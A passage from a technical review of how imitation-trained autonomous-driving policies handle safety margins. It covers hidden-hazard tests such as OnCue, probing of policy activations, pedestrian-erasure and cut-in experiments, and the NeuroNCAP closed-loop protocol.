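A policy can follow the same path as a human driver but lose the safety margin by arriving too early. Gao and colleagues trained about 5% of openpilot's parameters to produce a policy called Lao Siji, partly using states the policy reached while driving in a simulator. The simulator reconstructs scenes from real recordings, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

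Three versions of the final policy, each tested on the same 433 scenes, together caused 44 front collisions. Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing in 35 of them. The policy was ahead of the human in 31 of those, and the median lead was 2.0 s. In left turns, 9 of 10 collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic. If the human entered the crossing area 1.5 s after an oncoming car left it, a policy 2 s ahead would enter 0.5 s before the car left.

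The policy may not have learned this haste from human drivers. During training, a teacher program that knew the map corrected the policy's path but never lowered its speed. If the policy fell behind with nothing to give way to, the teacher's pace rule brought it back up to the speed of the human or of nearby traffic. The software that carries out the policy's plans also has a minimum speed, although it can go below this for bends and vehicles ahead. Gao and colleagues say both rules may have contributed, but they did not test the policy with either one removed. Because the other vehicles could not react, some of these collisions might also have been near misses on a real road.

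The policy's distance from vehicles ahead depended heavily on another rule, which limits its speed according to openpilot's estimate of the lead vehicle's motion. Without this limit and two minor rules, front collisions rose from 15 to 76 of the 433 scenes. In tests on earlier versions, training longer on human recordings gave the lowest error on recordings among the variants compared, but added the most at-fault collisions and road departures. That result is tentative because most of these tests used only one training run.

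### Where the results disagree

Jiang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues found that learned drivers could match typical human distances, while Siebinga and colleagues found shorter margins even among agents that completed the manoeuvre. The difference may arise because the first two groups measured distances throughout ordinary traffic, while Siebinga and colleagues measured them as a car crossed the lane line. If lane changes take up 2% of driving time, a policy could halve its margin during every one and barely change the overall distribution of gaps. An equally plausible reason is that Siebinga and colleagues' agents had an unusual reward and a short horizon. Only testing a cloned policy as it crosses the lane line could distinguish between these explanations.

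The Intelligent Driver Model matched human gaps worse than the cloned networks did but had almost no crashes, so a model that matches human gaps more closely is not necessarily safer. Its formula makes it brake harder as the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises, including in situations that are rare in the recordings. A cloned network has to learn that response from examples, and it can reproduce the usual gap without learning it.

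The evidence that learned drivers crash too often is stronger than the evidence about how close they come when they don't crash. Replayed traffic can exaggerate both problems because the recorded cars can't react to a policy's mistakes. Simulations in which one model drives every car can also exaggerate them, because the other cars make mistakes too. None of these studies placed a single cloned policy among realistic drivers who could react to it and compared its lowest TTC and PET values with those of human drivers.

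## Whether learned drivers prepare for hazards in advance

Policies trained on ordinary driving show little sign of preparing for hazards that are not yet visible. Some recent models have learned to slow down beside a parked vehicle that might hide someone, but mainly after engineers added demonstrations of this behavior.

Hidden hazards make good tests because they separate preparation from quick reactions. In the earlier example of a child stepping out 10 m ahead, a car travelling at 13 m/s with no room to swerve hits the child however quickly the driver reacts. With a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s², the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 8.8 m/s or less when the child appears. That speed depends only on what the driver did beforehand.

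### Building a hidden hazard

Ma and colleagues built their OnCue tests by inserting hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They timed each hazard against a reference car, so the timing doesn't depend on the policy under test. The reference car follows the recorded route at a speed set by the Intelligent Driver Model, and it responds to the recorded traffic but not to the inserted hazard.

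To build a test, the researchers choose a point on the reference car's path and calculate the contact time, when the car reaches that point, say after 5.0 s. For a reaction window of 1.5 s, the hazard must come into view 1.5 s before contact, at 3.5 s. They find the first point on the hazard's route that the reference car could see at that moment, then choose a hidden starting position from which the hazard can reach both points on time. A network trained on recorded movements fills in the rest of the hazard's motion. The hazard counts as visible once a line of sight from a sensor 2.3 m above the road has reached it in three successive frames.

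They then search a library of 1,316 manoeuvres for one that avoids the hazard. Each manoeuvre combines a speed plan, with braking of up to 8.3 m/s², and a steering plan, such as a swerve or a lane change. Let tₑ be the moment of exposure, and tᵥ the moment the hazard would have come into view if the vehicles hiding it were transparent.

| Label | Safe manoeuvre from tₑ | Safe manoeuvre from tᵥ | Tests |
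|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | yes | not needed | 484 |
| Anticipatory | none found | yes | 145 |
| Unresolved | none found | none found | 15 |

The labels depend on how the reference car drives. When Ma and colleagues reduced its desired speed by 20%, about half of the Anticipatory encounters with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive. Driving more slowly beforehand was a form of preparation, since it made those collisions avoidable after exposure. The test is therefore harder than the label suggests for a policy that arrives faster than the reference car, and easier for one that arrives more slowly.

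A simpler way to find such hazards is to keep the tests in which a planner collides when the hazard is hidden but not when it is visible. Ma and colleagues tried this on 515 candidate tests and kept 56. In 35 of the 56, the reference car still had a safe manoeuvre after the hazard became visible, so a collision there could come from a poor reaction and is weak evidence about preparation.

### Collisions that only earlier caution could prevent

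Ma and colleagues tested three rule-based planners that use the Intelligent Driver Model. The first responds only to visible road users. The second does the same with its desired speed cut to 30%. The third adds virtual road users near parked vehicles and in hidden lanes, and slows down for them. They also tested PDM-Closed, which simulates several candidate paths and picks the one that scores best on hand-written criteria, and LatentDriver. Of the five, only LatentDriver learned to drive from recordings.

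The table gives the planners' results on the 61 Anticipatory tests with pedestrians. The last column is the median distance each planner covered in four seconds on the same roads without the pedestrian.

| Planner | Hit a hidden pedestrian | Hit the pedestrian with transparent obstacles | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule-based car | 100.0% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| Slow rule-based car | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
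| Car with virtual hazards | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

The ordinary rule-based car hit every hidden pedestrian, as expected, since it drives much like the reference car. LatentDriver hit nearly three-quarters of them and drove the farthest when no pedestrian was there, so there is no sign that it slowed down near places where one could be hidden. The collisions it avoided are weak evidence that it prepared for the hazard, because a fast car can pass before the pedestrian arrives.

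The slow car's 11.6% shows that earlier caution could have prevented most of these collisions, but it overstates how well the car handled the pedestrians, some of whom had probably crossed before it arrived. Only 6.1% of its runs counted as safe responses, partly because a run can't count if the car arrives too late to meet the hazard on schedule.

Virtual hazards are an alternative to driving slowly everywhere. On the tests with hidden vehicles, the car with virtual hazards hit 16.0% of them and covered 49.3 m, while the slow car hit 11.1% and covered 36.7 m. But with pedestrians, the virtual hazards made the car both slower and less safe than the slow car.

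LatentDriver's scores are identical in the two visibility conditions, probably because its input includes only the road users inside an 80 by 20 m rectangle centred on the car. If the long side runs along the road, the rectangle extends 10 m to each side, and a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s enters it only two seconds before reaching the car's path. Making a parked van transparent may then leave the input unchanged. This limit hardly justifies keeping up speed, though, because a van parked beside the lane would normally be inside the rectangle.

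Recorded traffic can't react to an inserted hazard, and in 124 of the 644 tests the hazard also ran into a recorded road user. Leaving those tests out didn't change the pattern for pedestrians and cyclists, but it left only six Anticipatory tests with vehicles. Ma and colleagues did not test human drivers. Experienced drivers often check places where somebody could be hidden, but it is unknown how many of these 61 pedestrians they would have avoided.

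### What LatentDriver learned from

In *Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained LatentDriver, a cloned policy with some additions, on 487,002 eight-second Waymo recordings, about 1,080 hours in total. The car drove roughly straight in 59% of the recordings and stood still in 25%.

At each step, the network outputs six candidate movements with a probability for each. Training picks the candidate s that best matches where the human driver went next and minimises

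L = −log p_s − log N_s(x, y) − log Laplace_s(heading)

where p_s is the probability given to that candidate, and the other two terms measure how well it predicted the human's position and heading. This is the log-likelihood loss of ordinary behaviour cloning, applied to one candidate at a time. A second loss, with a weight of only 0.001, trains part of the network to predict its own internal description of the scene at the next time step, a tenth of a second ahead. Neither loss refers to hidden road users or to the distance from danger.

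The policy's input covers only two time steps. If a child ran behind a parked van three seconds ago, the input no longer includes the child, so the policy could prepare only by having learned to drive more slowly near parked vans in general.

Xiao and colleagues tested LatentDriver in simulated traffic with no inserted hazards. It safely covered most of its route in 94% of scenarios, compared with 96% when they replayed the human's own path, and it collided in about 3%. A policy can therefore come close to human results on the usual measures in ordinary recordings and still hit most of the pedestrians in the Anticipatory tests.

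The routes Xiao and colleagues supplied in training ended where the human's recorded path ended, so their length revealed how far the human had driven. Ma and colleagues used routes that continue along the map, and on these LatentDriver drove unusually far, 103 m in eight seconds. Further training on ordinary recordings with the longer routes reduced this to 71 m. Its collision rate on the Reactive tests still rose from 73.3% to 78.4%, so excess speed caused by the routes can't be the main reason for the collisions.

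### More time to react

Ma and colleagues also varied the reaction window while keeping the scene, the reference car's motion and the contact point the same. When they lengthened the window from 1 to 3 s, PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, while LatentDriver's rose from 66.0% to 82.0%.

The increase comes from 29 situations in which LatentDriver avoided the cyclist with a 1 s window but hit it with a 3 s window. In these, LatentDriver was about a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist came into view, so with the 1 s window it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. In the 104 situations where it hit the cyclist with both windows, its median lead was only 0.15 s. The cyclist has to move faster when the window is shorter, so the comparison changes the cyclist's speed as well as the time available. One second before reaching the contact point,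 a cyclist at 6 m/s is 6 m away, while one at 2 m/s is only 2 m away, which leaves less room for a car that arrives early.

LatentDriver braked at 3 m/s² or more in 25.9% of the cyclist runs with the short window and 13.3% of those with the long one. When it braked that hard, it collided in at most 3.3% of runs, compared with about 90% of the other runs. This suggests that it could often have stopped in time but rarely began to brake, although the runs in which it braked may have been easier.

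### Training on safe responses

The manoeuvres found by the search can also serve as demonstrations. Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver further on an equal mix of ordinary recordings and demonstrations of safe responses to hidden hazards, and compared it with a version given only the ordinary recordings. The demonstrations came from separate recordings. Where possible, the car in them stayed in its lane and braked no harder than necessary.

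| | Recordings only | Recordings and safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the hazard (Reactive tests) | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Safe response (Reactive tests) | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| Hit another road user (all tests) | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Distance in 8 s without the hazard | 71.1 m | 58.4 m |

Averaged over three training runs, the retrained policy's collision rate with the hazard was 54.8 percentage points lower than that of the version trained only on recordings, but it travelled 12.7 m less. To find out how much of the improvement came from lower speed, Ma and colleagues scaled down every movement of the recordings-only version. At the same average distance as the retrained policy, this slowed version achieved 57% of the reduction in collisions but rarely produced a safe response. In tests where the retrained policy travelled at least as far as the recordings-only version, its collision rate was still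 35.1 percentage points lower.

A second learned planner, PlanT, improved by 47.2 points after the same training, so the benefit isn't peculiar to LatentDriver.

The experiment provides little evidence about preparation, however. In the demonstrations with hidden hazards, the car starts responding only when the hazard becomes visible. In the others, the car responds earlier, but the vehicles that would otherwise hide the hazard are transparent. None of the demonstrations shows a driver slowing down because somebody might be behind a van. The reported improvement is also on Reactive tests, which a policy can pass without preparing.

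The lower progress could reflect caution near hiding places or general hesitation, and evidence from ordinary traffic suggests hesitation. In 148 natural encounters from the recordings, the retrained policy stopped about 29 times, compared with four for the version trained only on recordings. The rate of contact with the other road user rose from 3.4% to 23.4%, mostly because recorded cars behind the policy's car could not brake. When Ma and colleagues let those cars brake with a short delay, the contact rate fell to 4.1%.

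Training only on demonstrations with hidden hazards made the policy less hesitant. It covered 65.1 m instead of 58.4 m and lost only 3.2 points of the reduction in collisions. This is possibly because, in the transparent demonstrations, the car often braked while the hazard was still outside LatentDriver's input rectangle. The policy would then have learned to brake without a visible cause, like the CARLA learners whose expert braked for pedestrians the learners could not see. Ma and colleagues could not separate this effect from other differences between the two kinds of demonstration.

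### Late recognition or missing skill

A policy that hits a hazard may have recognised the danger too late, or recognised it but not known what to do. Jeon and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases by reading predictions from the internal activations of driving policies.

They divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid of squares, each 12.5 m wide. They then used linear probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to predict which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. One set of probes predicted this for nearby vehicles and another for the policy's own car. They treated the second set's predictions as a readout of the policy's plan.

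For collisions with other vehicles, they compared the probe's output shortly before impact with its average over whole episodes:

(w − a) / a

Here w is the average probability the probe assigns to a square in the period before the collision, and a is the average for that square over all driving. In the cloned policy, the signal was weak and spread out 40, 30 and 20 steps before impact, and it concentrated around the policy's own car only in the last 10 steps, or one second. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards, showed a similar pattern, but there were far fewer collisions to analyse.

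Braking one second before a collision is often too late. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and braking at a rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, a distance it would cover in v/(2b) seconds without braking. At 7 m/s², one second is enough only below 14 m/s (50 km/h), and only if the brakes act immediately.

To see whether an earlier or better prediction would have helped, Jeon and colleagues altered the activations directly. For another vehicle with internal features g, they computed

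g′ = g + (α / |S|) Σₛ wₛ

where wₛ is the probe's direction for a chosen square at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the change. This pushes the policy's internal state towards "that vehicle will be in this square". They then checked whether the plan probe moved in a sensible way.

The cloned policy's plan adapted or improved in 36 of 59 cases. In 43 of the 59, researchers had placed the other vehicle in the car's planned path, and the plan adapted in 28. In the other 16, they had corrected a wrong prediction, and the plan improved in eight. Among the 43 cases, the policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 that called for it and slowed down in four of five, but sped up in only four of 15.

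These results make late recognition a more likely explanation than an inability to avoid collisions, at least for changes of route. LatentDriver rarely brakes hard but usually succeeds when it does, which also fits late recognition. Five cases are too few to tell whether the same explanation holds for slowing down, which matters most beside the van. Jeon and colleagues also checked only how the decoded plan changed and did not let the altered policy drive, so they did not show that it would have avoided a real collision.

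The probes are crude. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, stayed below 10% when they predicted the movements of other vehicles. A linear probe may also miss information that the policy encodes nonlinearly, or detect information that the policy doesn't use. The grid is coarse too, with squares 12.5 m wide. A car that slows from 13 to 8 m/s is at most 5 m further back after one second than if it had kept its speed, so it often ends up in the same square.

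Jeon and colleagues examined only the lead-up to collisions, which excluded cases where the policy recognised the danger early and avoided it. Late recognition would stand out in such a sample even if it were uncommon overall. A comparison with near misses would show whether early recognition separates them from collisions.

Other models may recognize a hazard but fail to prepare for it. Cercola and colleagues point out that earlier work on driving shortcuts did not establish whether information about a hazard was missing or was present but had no effect on the plan. In Alpamayo-1.5, they found that the information was present but had little effect. Better recognition alone would not make such a model prepare for hazards.

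Jeon and colleagues also found that their cloned policy left the road more often when they removed all the other vehicles, even though driving should have become easier. This complicates the test that compares the same street with and without a parked van. If the policy changes speed when the van is removed, the cause could be that the empty scene is unfamiliar, rather than caution.

### Models that do slow down

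Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can learn to identify when someone may be hidden from view. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) fine-tuned such models on 1,000 scenes in which a hidden road user would have changed the car's plan. Small models with this training identified these road users better than larger models without it. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) tests whether models can infer a danger from clues such as a stopped bus, using only the frames before the danger becomes visible. Both papers measure the models' answers, not the car's speed, and a model's answer may not match its driving plan. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, could generate text saying that it should stop while barely changing its plan.

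Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide better counter-evidence in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They tested two vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which combine a vision-language model with a driving planner. They added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it to reconstructions of real streets. Each scene had a control version with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

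A rule-based expert provided the demonstrations. It slows at 2 m/s² to a speed of 4 m/s before reaching the parked vehicle, whether or not anybody is there. If the pedestrian comes into view d seconds away at that speed, the expert has 4d metres. It uses 2 m during a half-second delay and leaves 1 m at the end, so it must brake at

4² / (2(4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3) m/s²

In the hardest case, d = 1.1 s, the required deceleration is 5.7 m/s², which a car can manage. The pedestrian is then 4.4 m away. A car arriving at 8 m/s with the same half-second delay would travel 4 m before it began to brake, leaving 0.4 m in which to stop.

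Before this training, the models seldom slowed down in advance. AutoVLA scored 0.100 out of 1 for slowing before the pedestrian appeared, and ReCogDrive scored 0.297. After five rounds of training, the scores rose to 0.575 and 0.631. The share of critical moments at which the planned path avoided the pedestrian rose from 26.1% to 57.9% for AutoVLA and from 39.0% to 76.5% for ReCogDrive. Most of the gain came from slowing earlier, as braking after the pedestrian appeared remained weak.

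A cloned policy can therefore learn to prepare for a pedestrian it can't yet see. The demonstrations made this easier to learn than ordinary driving would, because the expert slowed to the same speed for every inserted vehicle. The slowdown was common and depended only on things the models could see.

The control scenes were essential to the result. When Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive without them, its planned paths avoided the pedestrian 94.4% of the time, but it learned to brake everywhere, and its progress score in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224. A third planner, LAW, had a perfect score for slowing in advance before any training of this kind, because it hardly moved. After training, it stalled much less and scored 0.872.

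All of these scores come from open-loop tests, in which the models planned from fixed points along a set approach. If the car is already slowing at those points, a model can score well by continuing the slowdown, even if it would never have started one. The models' initial scores were low, so they can't have continued any such slowdown automatically. But in simulations where the models controlled the car after the same training, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6%, while ReCogDrive's collision rate fell from 43.6% to 9.8%.

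Further closed-loop training reduced collision rates to 12.3% for AutoVLA and 4.9% for ReCogDrive, while both kept moving well in the control scenes. Both models drove more safely past parked vehicles, but the closed-loop scores don't distinguish slowing in advance from braking afterwards.

Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a full-sized car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, and the version trained in open loop did so in four of five. When the dummy appeared, the version trained in open loop was travelling at 2.87 m/s and had 3.6 s left, while the original was travelling at 3.98 m/s and had 1.9 s left.

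The control trials cast doubt on whether the policy was slowing down for a hazard it couldn't see. With the parked vehicle but no dummy, the trained version slowed less, to a median lowest speed of 3.91 m/s. If it had been reacting only to the parked vehicle, it should have slowed about as much in both kinds of trial. With five trials of each kind, the difference could be due to chance, or the camera may have picked up part of the dummy before it counted as visible.

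## Tests in which the margin is reduced

Ordinary traffic seldom threatens a driver's safety margin, so a policy that protects the margin can behave much like one that has only learned typical actions. To tell them apart, researchers take a situation the policy handles well and shrink the gap, raise the speed or shorten the warning, as Ma and colleagues did with OnCue's reaction windows. A policy that protects its margin should respond more strongly as the danger grows, while one that has only learned typical actions will continue much as before until it collides with something.

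### How much braking a scene demands

The required deceleration is the constant braking that would just stop a car travelling at speed v within a distance d:

a = v² / (2d)

Suppose a pedestrian is 10 m ahead. To stop in time, a car travelling at 4 m/s must brake at 0.8 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. At 8 m/s it must brake at 3.2 m/s². Halving the distance to 5 m while keeping the speed at 4 m/s requires only 1.6 m/s². Both changes cut the time to collision from 2.5 s to 1.25 s, but doubling the speed requires twice as much braking as halving the distance. If the car travelling at 8 m/s waits half a second before braking, it uses up 4 of its 10 m and then needs 5.3 m/s².

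When the vehicle ahead is moving, v is the closing speed, so a car that cuts in at the same speed requires no braking, however short a headway it leaves.

A policy can pass a harder test without responding to the hazard. LatentDriver avoided some cyclists because it had already passed before they arrived, and a policy that barely moves avoids nearly everything. Running the same scene without the hazard exposes both cases, because the policy's plan will hardly change. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) scores planners on 356 pairs of simulated scenarios, each consisting of a collision scenario and a hazard-free twin. A planner passes a pair only if it avoids the collision and raises no false alarm in the twin.

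### The same scene without the pedestrian

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving policies on real camera frames. They erased a pedestrian near the car's path and compared the plans each policy made from the original and edited frames. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all of the original frames and in 8.5% of the edited ones.

For one set of tests, Yang and colleagues used 246 scenes from Singapore in the NAVSIM data. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so staying still was usually the right plan whether or not a pedestrian was there. To create danger, they also ran each policy with the car's input speed set to 4 or 8 m/s. They then examined the cases where the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of the pedestrian's recorded path, after allowing for the size of the car and the person. These made up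 787 of the 4,428 combinations of scene, speed and policy.

A response counted as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least 0.5 m, averaged over 2.5 s, and increased the average clearance by at least 0.5 m. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9%) met both conditions, although braking at only 0.5 m/s² throughout is enough to meet the first. The median change in clearance was at most 0.03 m for every policy, and the median change in planned distance at most 0.08 m.

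Yang and colleagues also measured hazard sensitivity on their main set of frames, which came from the nuScenes recordings of Boston and Singapore:

HS = ¼ [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)]

Each Δ is the value for the plan made with the pedestrian minus the value for the plan made without the pedestrian. A is 1 if the plan never touches the pedestrian and 0 if it does. C is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. T is the share of the 2.5 s that passes before the plan first comes within 1 m of the pedestrian, and S is the average clearance. A score of 0 means the pedestrian's presence made the plan no safer. To score the human, Yang and colleagues used the recorded path instead of the plan made with the pedestrian.

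| Policy | Planned distance relative to the human | Hazard sensitivity | Planned collisions at 8 m/s | Same, pedestrian erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
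| Human driver | 1.00 | 0.57 | – | – |

DiffusionDrive's planned trajectories hit few pedestrians only because they were slow. They covered half the human's distance and hit almost as few pedestrians when the pedestrian was invisible to the policy. Planned distance doesn't explain all the differences in collision rate, however, since AutoVLA's rate was nearly three times as high as Alpamayo-1.5's even though the two planned to drive about equally far.

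Some of the apparent successes seem to be due to chance. With the pedestrian present, DiffusionDrive's plan changed from a collision to a miss in nine cases and from a miss to a collision in five. For SimLingo, the counts were 21 and 30. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The policies' response did not grow with the danger either. The rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and required deceleration was negative for five policies, and DiffusionDriveV2's correlation of 0.23 could be due to chance. But the human's correlation was only 0.13. A driver who already yields in mild cases has little room to score higher in severe ones, so a flat response is a bad sign only when it is also weak.

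For all six policies, darkening the images to look like night changed the plans more than erasing the pedestrian did. A careful driver would slow down in the dark, but DiffusionDrive's planned speed rose by 37%.

### How far to trust the 1.9%

The definition of avoidance may miss some proper stops, because a stop can have a smaller average clearance than a collision. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 m ahead of a car doing 8 m/s. A plan that keeps this speed hits the pedestrian and ends up 10 m beyond them after 2.5 s, with an average distance of 5 m. A plan that brakes at 4 m/s² stops 2 m short and stays there, so its average distance over the same 2.5 s is only 4.1 m.

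The count of 15 could therefore be too low, but the typical case contained no such stop, because the stop in this example shortens the plan by 12 m and the median change was at most 0.08 m. Hazard sensitivity also detects such stops better, because three of its four parts depend on contact, the closest approach or its timing. The same stop would score about 0.3, well above the score of any of the six policies.

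All of these results are open-loop, so a policy that failed to brake in one plan might have braked in the next. That only partly excuses the failure, because each plan covers 2.5 s and should already include any braking the policy is about to do. Waiting also makes it harder to stop in time. At 8 m/s with 10 m left to stop, a delay of 0.75 s raises the required deceleration from 3.2 to 8 m/s², which is about the most a car can achieve.

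The imposed speeds are a more serious problem, because pairing a speed of 8 m/s with images from a stationary car creates an input unlike any recording. Yang and colleagues found the same low rate at the recorded speeds, but only 53 cases at those speeds required a response, and one of them was avoidance.

Unfamiliar images can't explain the whole result. Four of the six policies had not trained on data like the nuScenes frames, which may have lowered their hazard sensitivity. But AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 had trained on such data, and their sensitivity was only 0.02 and 0.01. The 1.9% came from the NAVSIM scenes, where only SimLingo, which learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, was outside its domain.

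Some of the six policies are not pure imitators. DiffusionDriveV2 and AutoVLA also went through reinforcement learning, and Alpamayo-1.5's training data included questions and answers about traffic scenes. LTF and DiffusionDrive, which learned to match recorded human paths, are the clearest cases of imitation, so their low scores of 0.03 and 0.06 are the most relevant here, though they come from the unfamiliar nuScenes frames. DiffusionDriveV2's score of 0.10 gives no sign that reinforcement learning damaged a response learned through imitation.

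The pedestrians' behaviour matters most for interpreting the collisions. Many probably walked in front of the recorded car because it had stopped for them or for a red light. If the car had approached at 8 m/s, some would have waited at the kerb, and a human driver might reasonably have kept going, expecting them to wait. The number of planned collisions is therefore not an estimate of how many people these policies would hit, and some of the 787 cases may not have needed the response the test required.

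The human score of 0.57 has a related weakness. Yang and colleagues compared the human's recorded path with each policy's plan for the scene without the pedestrian, so the difference also reflects any other reason the human had for driving differently. A driver waiting at a red light could score well without noticing the pedestrian. An unknown part of the gap between 0.57 and 0.10 therefore has nothing to do with pedestrians, and Yang and colleagues treat 0.57 as a reference rather than a ceiling.

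### Cars that cut in

When another car cuts in, the policy loses part of its margin without having made a mistake. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report cut-in tests on a diffusion planner, including versions they had tuned in different ways. They inserted a simulated car into 200 recorded scenes and had it move into the planner's lane according to 42 scripts. The planner's car travelled at 20 to 50 km/h and the other car at 10 to 40 km/h, with a starting gap of 5 to 17 m. The other car moved sideways at 0.6 to 1.6 m/s, so it took 2.2 to 5.8 s to cover the 3.5 m between lanes. In four more scripts, a car ahead in the same lane braked as hard as physically possible.

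| Version of the planner | Collisions, cut-in | Collisions, car ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 17.0% | 48.0% |
| Tuned to maximise a reward | 39.8% | 67.0% |
| Tuned on preferences, with imitation | 18.5% | 53.5% |

The first kind of tuning trained the planner to score well on a hand-written reward for progress, route following, comfort and safety. The second trained it to prefer the human's recorded path to paths from reward-tuned versions of the planner, and added a squared-error term that kept its path close to the human's. When Li, Javanmardi and colleagues left out that imitation term, the planner broke down and planned an average speed of 46.6 m/s, compared with 4 m/s for the base planner.

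Cut-in collisions more than doubled after reward tuning, but this doesn't show that rewards in general erode margins. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues sampled 400 scenes from the site where they ran these tests and found no other active road user in any of them. Without other road users, the reward's collision term would have provided no training signal there, while its progress term still rewarded driving further.

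The study also measured the danger for every combination of seven gaps, from 5 to 25 m, and six speeds for the other car, from 10 to 60 km/h, with the planner's car always going 50% faster. At the highest speed, the cars close at 8.3 m/s, and the deceleration needed to avoid a collision rises from 1.4 m/s² at 25 m to 6.9 m/s² at 5 m. Time to collision was much shorter for the reward-tuned version than for the preference-tuned one, although each combination had only 15 scenes.

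These figures measure the room a planner leaves in advance more than how it reacts. The planner sees the other car drive at a constant speed for three seconds and makes a single plan, which the test compares with the cut-in or braking that follows. It can't react to the manoeuvre because the manoeuvre hasn't begun when it plans. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues attribute the high collision rate behind braking cars to a lack of emergency braking in the training data, but even a planner trained on plenty of such data would have had no sign that it needed to brake. The collision check is also crude, using a circle of 0.5 m, and Li and colleagues recommend comparing the versions rather than relying on the absolute rates.

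Closed-loop tests let a planner respond when another car moves. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) tested two diffusion planners on 25 scenes from the nuPlan benchmark in which a car cut in and braked. Both drove much worse than in the original scenes. When the gap was small, one often reacted too late, while the other occasionally braked harder and avoided a collision. *CrashDojo* (2026) used generated traffic to challenge planners in 100 nuPlan scenes. The threatening vehicle and the planner's car collided in 34.5% of runs with learned planners and 9.7% of runs with rule-based planners, which included the Intelligent Driver Model.

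### Pressure from behind

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, Du (2022) tested two imitation-trained planners in 1,250 four-second scenes. The planners were tested again after a search made each nearby car either aggressive or cautious, choosing the combination that brought the cars closest together and caused the most accidents. Rear collisions rose from one to seven for Du's planner and from one to eight for Lyft's Urban Driver. Neither planner had a front collision in either test.

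Du attributes the rear collisions to the planners being too passive when another car came up behind them. A version retrained to speed up when followed had five rear collisions instead of seven, but high-risk moments rose from 60 to 111. If the drop from seven to five wasn't chance, the planner gained room behind by giving up room in front. There were no front collisions, which is mild evidence that the forward margin held. However, both planners had practised correcting their own deviations during training, which plain behaviour cloning doesn't include.

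Rear collisions also depend heavily on how the simulator moves the following cars. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four planners through the same scenes with two kinds of traffic. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 195 of 656 runs ended in a collision that was not the planner's fault, nearly always because a following car hit the planner's car. When the other vehicles could brake, there were nine such collisions. The number of collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly.

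### The NeuroNCAP protocol

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop test of this kind for planners that drive from camera images, modelled on the European safety tests for new cars. It uses a neural network to reconstruct real nuScenes scenes and render them from new viewpoints. The test removes the moving traffic and inserts one vehicle, which the planner's car will hit after about four seconds if it keeps its speed and steering. The inserted vehicle is either stationary in the lane, approaching head-on after drifting across, or crossing from the side. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes.

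A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / reference speed)

where the reference speed is the impact speed if the planner does nothing. If that would be 10 m/s and the planner cuts it to 4 m/s, the run scores 2.4.

The stationary scenes are fairly easy. A car travelling at speed v that is T seconds from a stationary obstacle is vT metres away, so it must decelerate at v/(2T) to stop in time. At 10 m/s and four seconds, that is 1.25 m/s². Even a car that waits until two seconds before impact needs only 2.5 m/s². Braking alone can't prevent the head-on collisions, because the other car keeps coming, so the planner has to steer.

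| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only (2024) | 0.84 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 88.6% |
| VAD, network only (2024) | 0.47 | 0.04 | 1.45 | 92.5% |
| VAD with collision correction (2024) | 3.77 | 1.44 | 3.05 | 50.7% |
| Simple braking rule (2024) | 4.72 | 1.80 | 1.43 | 69.9% |
| SparseDrive (2026) | 4.94 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 28.0% |
| DiffusionDrive (2026) | 4.81 | 3.22 | 2.85 | 37.5% |

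In 2024 tests, plans taken directly from the networks hit a stationary vehicle in about nine runs out of ten. A simple rule that braked whenever UniAD's own detections showed something less than two seconds ahead crashed in fewer than one in ten of the stationary-vehicle runs. UniAD's detections therefore contained the information needed to avoid most of these crashes, but its plans did not use it.

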